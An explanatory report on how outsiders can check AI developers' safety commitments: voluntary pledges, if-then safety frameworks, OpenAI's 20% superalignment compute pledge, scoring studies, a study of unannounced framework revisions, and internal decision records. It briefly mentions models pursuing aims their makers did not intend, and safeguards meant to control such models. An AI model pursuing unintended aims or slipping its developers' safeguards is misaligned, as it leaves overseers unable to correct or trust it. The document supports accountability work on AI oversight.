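# How to check whether AI developers keep their safety commitments

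## What have AI developers promised, and what counts as keeping a promise?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and misuse, and in some cases to stop work if they cannot make a model safe enough. Many of these promises are now in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve developers. The developers wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them. The evidence needed to check whether a framework still constrains the company that wrote it depends on what exactly the company promised.

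### From the White House to Seoul

AI developers made their first joint promises in July 2023, when seven US companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints them. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on significant new models, research harms to society, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change. The commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, and none of the eight required a company to hold a model back.

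Some of these commitments are easy to check, such as a promise to publish a report with a new model. A promise to "prioritize research on societal risks" is harder to check because almost any research budget would satisfy it. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report, noted that the companies had accepted some outside oversight without any detail on who would audit them or hold them accountable. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) singled out underspecified commitments as a problem policymakers should fix.

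The first framework followed within two months. Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September to address catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic wrote that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later that year. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework before the Seoul summit of May 2024, bringing the total to three detailed policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models and tracks such policies.

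At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and the signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which matters a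 great deal for checking whether companies keep their commitments.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, and the European Union's Code of Practice places similar duties on its signatories. Developers also continue to make new promises. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

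### The if-then commitment

Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, then we will do Y". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, examined one part by part in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

The "if" is a capability threshold, meaning a specified level of dangerous ability. In Karnofsky's example, the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is a set of safeguards. In this example, the developer may release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice from it, and may store the weights only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot put these safeguards in place promises not to deploy or even store the model until it can, which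 in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

The promise appealed partly because people who disagreed about the danger could all accept it. Those who expected dangerous models within a year would anticipate safeguards soon, while those who thought such models would never arrive would anticipate little more than a programme of tests.

The promise is less firm because it depends on imperfect tests. Developers can't run the experiment that would settle whether a model helps novices build a weapon, which would mean giving the model to some novices and nothing to a control group, then seeing who succeeds. They mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and argue from a poor score that the model is far from the threshold. A good score proves less, because the test is easier than the real task and the model may have memorised similar problems. A model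 can also look harmless because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the threshold is near rather than waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

The first three frameworks followed this scheme, but some made firmer commitments than others. OpenAI's barred the release of any model that still scored above "medium" risk after safeguards, and barred further development of any model above "high". Anthropic tied each of its "AI safety levels" to security and misuse measures and committed to pause if it could not meet them. Google DeepMind named its capability levels but left the safeguards for each to be decided case by case. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols". Failing to pause could therefore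 break Anthropic's promise but not necessarily Google DeepMind's.

### Four ways for a promise to fail

Erosion is the process by which a commitment stops constraining decisions. A developer can erode a commitment by breaking, rewriting, reinterpreting or removing it. Most of the examples below come from Gallagher's 2026 article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company safety policies.

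A breach is conduct that contradicts the text in force. Anyone can check whether a developer published a framework by a promised deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI signed the Seoul commitments, but by the deadline it had published only a draft framework made up largely of placeholders. It published a more complete version in August 2025, six months late. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework, though the list is undated.

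A developer can keep a rule but change what it requires by rewriting it. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher says the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic also kept its older, more detailed policy, so in this case the weaker wording matters for what a regulator can enforce.

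A developer can reinterpret a commitment without changing its wording. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher reads the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards at that rating against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, an ability the company said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. Nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement before the model was released.

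Removal is the plainest of the four: the developer deletes the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause.

These failures take different evidence to detect. An outsider can find rewriting and removal by comparing two versions of a document, if someone kept the old one. There can be many versions to keep. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, four of them dated between February and May 2026. To prove a breach, an outsider needs facts about what the company did. Reinterpretation is even harder to prove, because the outsider also needs to know how the company understood its own words before it had a reason to read them differently.

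A developer can change a promise without breaking it. The Seoul commitments allow signatories' approaches to "evolve" as long as they explain the change publicly, so a developer can weaken its framework and still comply if it publishes its reasons. Some revisions are improvements. Google DeepMind, for example, said in its first framework that it intended to match specific safeguards to specific capability levels in a later version. Anyone who calls a revision an erosion has to show that it requires less of the developer than the old text did.

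### Why outsiders struggle to check

An outsider would have to know several things to catch a breach of an if-then commitment: how the model scored, how hard the testers tried, which safeguards were running, and whether staff were already using the model inside the company. Developers keep nearly all of this private. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists what companies could disclose before a large training run, including its expected dates, the amount of computation, a description of the data, and whether they expect the model to approach a risk threshold. Without such facts, an outsider may not know that the developer is now obliged to test the model.

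Outsiders can have little evidence for judging whether a company has kept a commitment, as a case from February 2026 shows. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a document of its own. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.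 This inference is reasonable but unconfirmed, because only Google could disclose which model was answering users that week.

The developer also writes the rule, runs the test and judges the result. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said in remarks that Gallagher quotes that the company's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding otherwise could have forced it to slow down while competitors carried on. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure, but outsiders have little evidence to check this against.

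The Seoul text lets signatories withhold sensitive commercial information from the public, though they should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. It also asks them to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess whether they follow their frameworks, which leaves them free to involve no outsiders. But on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR, would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

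### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Access alone would not have been enough to check one of the field's best-known promises, because its wording didn't specify what to count. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the following four years. Compute means the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that AI research uses.

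The words "to date" limit the pledge to compute OpenAI had already secured when it made the promise. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and obtained another 900 by 2027. The pledge would then come to 20 units, or 2% of the eventual total. A reader who thought it covered all the compute would expect 200. The South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT maker's mission to prevent AI going rogue* left out "to date" when it paraphrased the pledge, and reported the figure as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years".

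By May 2024 both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews, but the sources said its leadership routinely refused the team's requests. One source added that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

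The sources were anonymous, OpenAI did not respond to Fortune, and one source disagreed with the others about when the trouble began. Leike, however, wrote publicly that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". There is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but it does not show that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI had promised the compute for work on a problem rather than to a particular team, and had written that it expected "many teams to contribute". The four years also run until July 2027, so on the most generous reading the company could still keep its promise.

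To judge the pledge, an outsider would have needed at least these figures, none of which came with the announcement:

| Words of the pledge | What they left open | Figures needed |
|---|---|---|
| "20% of the compute we've secured to date" | Whether chips on order counted, and whether the unit was chips or hours of their use | Total compute secured by July 2023, in a stated unit |
| "over the next four years" | Whether the spending would be even or come at the end | A schedule, and the amount used each quarter |
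| "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | Which work counted | A list of qualifying projects and the compute each one used |

In 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it was not doing so, what percentage it did dedicate (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then restated the pledge as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024).

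Altman's wording reinterprets the commitment in OpenAI's favour. In 2023 OpenAI described the Superalignment team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, but under Altman's wording that existing work also counts towards the 20%. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' commitments, has argued that companies should distinguish plans from binding commitments and show that they are doing what they announced. OpenAI could largely have done this by stating a total and publishing a quarterly figure.

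Such figures come from inside the company, as do the decisions behind them. Three internal mechanisms can help hold a developer to its commitments. A decision record is a written account, made at the time, of what the company decided, who decided it, what evidence they relied on and what objections they overruled. A halting threshold is a capability threshold at which the developer has said in advance that it will stop or delay training, internal use or release. A formal channel for dissent, with a right to an answer, allows staff who see the test results and the budgets to object before a decision takes effect.

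## How much can be checked from published documents alone?

Researchers with no inside access have checked developers' commitments by scoring what the companies publish and by comparing successive versions of their safety frameworks. Others can repeat this work because the evidence is public. But the companies decide what to publish, so these studies measure what companies disclose more reliably than how they act.

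### Scores against the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tested whether sixteen companies had done what they promised the White House. The companies were the seven original signatories, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

Because the commitments were so loosely worded, the researchers first divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original text. The seventh commitment, on societal risks, produced four: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then wrote a test for each indicator. A company passed the one on trust and safety teams if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed that test.

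Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They gave a 1 if they found company documents showing that the company had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The team used only what each company had disclosed itself by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

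The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with 13%. Scores varied as much between commitments as between companies:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
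| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for the commitment on model weights because it scores Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another. This commitment ranks last with either average. The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks, although they had nothing to label. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

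A zero means that the researchers found no public proof. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, requires a company to publish anything. A company could guard its model weights well and still score zero because it hasn't published how, perhaps for good security reasons.

Public reporting is different because a company that publishes nothing has not done what it promised. Only five of the sixteen companies had reported safety evaluations of their leading model. The other eleven did not necessarily all break their promise, because a company that had released no model covered by the commitments did not have to report. The commitments covered only models more powerful than those then on the market or, for the September signatories, than the company's own best.

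A 1 doesn't prove much about a company's overall conduct either. Meta earned the point for child protection by partnering with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show which actions companies took because of the commitments and which they would have taken anyway. The researchers suggest that companies report what they have done about a commitment, perhaps six months after making it. They commend a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments alongside the actions it has taken. The page gives outsiders specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its commitments.

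### Scores for the frameworks themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores what companies promise rather than what they have done. The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. They scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on every criterion and published a quotation and their reasoning for each score. A developer that wrote "we may consider" a measure scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

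Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would have scored 54%. No developer reached 25% on defining how much risk it was willing to accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

A low score suggests that an outsider could never check much, but it isn't evidence of a broken promise, because the developer may have promised little. If a framework lets a company pause development "as appropriate", neither pausing nor continuing would contradict it.

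The researchers checked whether a commitment existed but did not judge its quality, so a developer could earn credit for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers also had a disclosed interest in one result because SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Rankings depend heavily on what the scorers count. Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind here, by 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which also counts safety research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

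### The review that NPR reported

In July 2026, *Here & Now*, a radio programme from NPR and the Boston station WBUR, reported that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) attributed the finding to a third-party review, the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, produces the index twice a year.

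For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June 2026. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five replied. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The index also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger thresholds, which the reviewers called a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

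Anyone can check the finding about pause pledges by comparing the old and new texts. The Future of Life Institute's grades are harder to retrace because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only averages. Its evidence on frameworks drew on SaferAI's indicators and research, so the two organizations' assessments are not fully independent. The institute acknowledges that it had to assume official company reports were truthful, and that it struggled to distinguish companies with poor safety practices from those that disclose little about their practices.

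To check whether the companies had backed away "quietly," someone would also have to compare each change with what the developer told readers about it.

### How to measure a silent revision

*Silent Revision*, by Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute, examines how much a reader would learn about a revised framework from the developer's own account of the revision, which might be a changelog, a marked-up text or an announcement. It reports a silent revision rate, the share of material changes that the account does not identify.

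The study covers the twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Zhu collected 43 framework files and recorded nine companion documents, such as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Each retrieved file has a cryptographic fingerprint, so anyone can later confirm it is unaltered. Seven developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions: four by xAI, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver.

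For every commitment in the older version, the coder looked for a counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. The coder then searched the newer version for additions. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who was involved, how strongly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Rewording a sentence therefore counted only if it changed one of these, as replacing "will" with "may" does.

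Next came the developer's account. A change was announced if a reader of the account alone would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without making clear what had happened to it. It was silent if the account gave no such pointer. Four changes from the study show the difference:

| Change to the framework | The developer's account | Code |
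|---|---|---|
| Meta had promised not to release a "high"-risk model. It now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. | A changelog entry gives the old rule and the new one | Announced |
| Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve. | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Partly announced |
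| Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. | The announcement reported that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels | Partly announced |
| OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. | None of the twelve changelog entries mentions it | Silent |

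Zhu calculated two rates because a partial announcement can reasonably count either way:

Strict rate = (partly announced + silent changes) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

The gap between the two is the share of changes that the developer partly announced.

### Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, more than in any other revision in the study. It weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. It announced 28 of the changes, partly announced 31 and did not announce the other 27.

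The strict rate is (31 + 27)/86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27/86, or 31%. Someone who read only Anthropic's account would therefore have learned what happened in about a third of cases. In roughly another third, they would have known which part of the policy to look at but not what had changed.

Anthropic explained the best-known change, the removal of its commitment to pause, at length, so it did not make that change quietly. It was less clear about when it would test its models. Version 2.2 required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of how far a model had advanced) or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Version 3.0 instead has the company publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule without mentioning that it had dropped the fourfold trigger, and Zhu coded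 the change as partly announced.

Among the unannounced changes, Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline, and removed detailed commitments on security audits from the policy. The closest remaining text is in its compliance framework, which states more generally that the company tests its security controls regularly and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic's account of the revision did not connect the two documents. It ran to more than 14,000 words, but it explained the reasoning behind the revision and did not list each change.

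### What the study found across developers

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the developer. These eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision to 86% for Microsoft's.

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu's formula can't produce a rate without an account to compare with the text, so the 64% excludes 88 material changes by xAI, the developer that explained its revisions least.

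Developers loosened existing commitments much more often than they tightened them. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. That includes 54 cases in which a commitment became stronger in some ways and weaker in others, which Zhu counts as weakened. Without them the share falls to 70%. The 75% also excludes 173 new commitments. If they are included, loosened commitments make up slightly under half of all material changes. The count doesn't show whether the new commitments make up for the loosening of the old ones.

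The study found that weakened commitments were less visible than strengthened ones. On the strict reading, which counts partial announcements as silent, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, which counts only changes that developers didn't mention at all, the figures are 33% and 30%. Most of the gap on the strict reading therefore comes from partial announcements, which name a topic without making clear what changed. These account for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings.

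Even the strict gap is less certain than its statistical test suggests. The test gives a probability of about 2% that a gap this large would arise by chance, but it treats every change as independent. Changes within one revision share the same authors and the same account, and Zhu warns elsewhere in the paper that this kind of test overstates precision for that reason. The pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions, but several of those contain very few strengthenings. OpenAI's has two, and Anthropic's version 3.0 has four.

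Zhu considers two theories of organisations that might explain the gaps in changelogs. The first is "structural secrecy", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used in her work on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Specialised staff each see only their own part of a problem, so nobody sees the whole. This would explain why changelogs have gaps, but not why the gaps should favour the company. According to the second theory, organisations separate the formal structure they display from what they do, which would make unflattering changes harder to see. Zhu finds that the strict results fit this theory better but draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write changelogs may be keener to describe new measures.

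### How far to trust the figures

No human other than Zhu coded the documents independently. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows one by one and spot-checked 45 of the rest. For later checks, the same model repeated the coding three times, fresh copies of it coded 249 disputed rows without seeing the earlier answers, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. All the models used Zhu's rules. Their agreement shows that models can apply the rules fairly consistently, but a human reader with no stake in the hypothesis might have applied them differently. Anthropic made all the models, and two of the twelve revisions were to its own policy.

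The two other models agreed closely with Zhu's codes on whether a change was material and on what had happened to the commitment. They scored at least 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On whether the developer had announced the change, they scored only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require even for tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced. They shifted the strict rate in the sample only modestly, from 58% under Zhu's codes to 52% and 55% under the other models' codes.

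The lenient rate was much less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, mainly because about eighty changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Of the study's main results, the finding that developers mostly loosened their existing commitments is therefore the best supported, and the 30% figure is the least reliable.

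Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Both rates count every change equally, so dropping a promise to pause affects them as much as dropping a promise to keep a list. Nobody has calculated comparable rates for safety policies in other industries, so it is hard to judge whether 64% is unusually high.

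Zhu has released the documents, the coding sheet and a package of instructions for new coders, so others can supply the missing human check.

### Redlines, changelogs and announcements

A developer can describe a revision in a redline, which marks every insertion and deletion; a changelog, which lists the changes the developer chooses to mention; or a prose announcement. On the strict reading, developers left 61% of changes unmentioned when they published a changelog and 70% when they published only an announcement. With just eight revisions to compare, that gap could easily be due to chance.

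Zhu argues that the number of separate items matters more than the length of the account. Microsoft's six changelog entries had to cover 21 material changes, and its strict rate was 86%. OpenAI's twelve entries had to cover 42, and its rate was 57%. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more items tended to leave fewer changes silent (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But dividing the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover brings the correlation close to zero (−0.13). The case for longer lists therefore rests more on common sense than on these data. Readers can see what changed from a line such as Meta's, which gives the old rule and the new one, but not from "adjusting the update cadence".

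Redlines performed best, almost by definition. Anthropic is the only developer in the study to have published them, and it has done so for every revision since version 3.0. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes. The two written summaries published with it omitted two of the five on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading.

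Even with a redline, readers have to work out which changes matter. This one marked fifteen passages and did not distinguish the six purely editorial ones, such as a new date and version number, from the nine that changed commitments. Anthropic did not state in any text whether two of the five material changes made the policy stronger or weaker. Zhu therefore recommends that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the policy, which goes further than the explanations that California and the EU now require. Readers could then use the redline to check that the list was complete.

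Anthropic didn't publish a redline showing what changed in version 3.0, its largest revision, but anyone who has that version and the previous one can make a redline in a few minutes with ordinary software.

### Who keeps the old versions?

Developers don't always keep old versions available. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog describing four versions, but by the time of Zhu's study the company had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework. Outsiders can read Anthropic's description of the changes, including revisions to its risk tiers in March 2026, but can't check it against the earlier texts. Fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages.

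Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with altered text but kept the same version number. Most of the alterations were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link, but one that Meta made in March 2025 was more substantial. Meta's original framework covered models that would "match or exceed" the most capable existing ones, and the replacement covered only those that would exceed them. Two people who downloaded "version 1.1" a few weeks apart could therefore have copies that cover different models.

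The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower continuously monitors AI companies' policy documents and logs edits, including those the companies did not announce. The log can show that a text changed and roughly when, even if the developer later removes the old file. It also gives journalists and researchers a reason to ask about a change while the decision is still recent.

The watchtower doesn't measure how often developers leave changes unannounced, or test whether they are less likely to announce changes that weaken their commitments. Zhu's study does this more systematically, but it needs someone to have preserved the documents first. Neither method shows whether staff followed the old text while it was in force.

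### Late and missing system cards

System cards, which some developers call model cards, are the published documents that come closest to showing what a developer actually did, because they report the tests and safeguards for a particular model. Both SaferAI and Zhu left them out of their studies to concentrate on standing commitments. An outsider can check the most basic promise about system cards by comparing the model's release date with the card's publication date.

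xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out. The framework's own history makes the omission look worse. An earlier draft had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. When xAI published its final framework in August, those thresholds were gone. This sequence doesn't establish why xAI removed them, but an outsider could reconstruct it from public evidence.

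Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 under the label "experimental" and published its model card about three weeks later. Google had promised the White House that it would report on significant new models when it released them to the public. Whether it broke that promise depends partly on whether an experimental version counts as a release. If it doesn't, a company could offer a model to the public and delay the report for as long as it called the model experimental.

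The delay also leaves open whether Google had finished its safety tests before people began using the model. It might have finished them in March and taken three weeks to write them up, or it might still have been testing in April. Readers could tell which if the card gave the date of each test.

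## What can a written record of a safety decision prove?

A dated internal record would establish when Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, because such records show what a company knew and when. They are weaker evidence that the company's stated reasons were its real ones, or that its decision was sound.

### What a useful record holds

The record should let someone who was not present retrace the decision. It should start with a precise question, such as "May we release this model to all customers on Tuesday with these filters running?", because people can't later check the answer to a question as vague as "Is the model safe?"

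The record needs to show what evidence was available at the time, including which version of the model staff tested, when they tested it, and what they had not tested. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it had relied largely on evidence up to 20 August, when it finished its main draft. A cut-off date like this lets readers distinguish evidence the company overlooked from evidence that did not yet exist.

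The record should also quote the rule the company applied, with its version number, and explain how the decision-makers interpreted it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an internal note written before the release could have shown that OpenAI already interpreted the disputed clause as it later did in public, though not that this interpretation was correct.

The record should also name the people who made the decision and state whether they followed the advice they received. Objections are most useful in the objector's own words, with the response beside them. Finally, the record should state what would reopen the decision, such as a new test result, an incident or a set date. Otherwise the decision can remain in force long after the reasons for it no longer apply.

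### Why the date matters

Later explanations of a decision can mislead even when nobody lies. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When people later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember higher numbers than they had given for events they believed had happened.

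Someone writing before the outcome also doesn't know which facts will look damning afterwards, so can't easily leave them out. US federal courts accept business records that would otherwise count as hearsay partly on condition that someone made them in the ordinary course of work, at or near the time of the events they describe. But an early date is not enough. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered as evidence a statement its train driver gave two days after a collision. The Supreme Court refused to admit it because the railway had taken the statement with lawsuits in mind rather than to help run trains.

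When the original text of a safety decision survives, readers can see what the developer judged at the time and what it left out. In its first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic judged the risk from its models in one category of chemical and biological weapons to be very low. In August it raised this to low, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company had found that its filters against biological misuse had been off on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, and it acknowledged that the February assessment had not considered those platforms.

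### Anthropic's risk reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, the evidence about their abilities, and the safeguards in place. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and list noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described last time. It also publishes a system card with each model. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic said it was trying to publish separate reports on model behaviour more often.

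Specialists at Anthropic draft the risk report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide what it means for development and release. They send their decisions, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission. The board and the trust have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

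The public gets a redacted version. Anthropic may remove material to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with few redactions. The procedure does not require Anthropic to publish the internal comments, where a reader would expect to find the objections.

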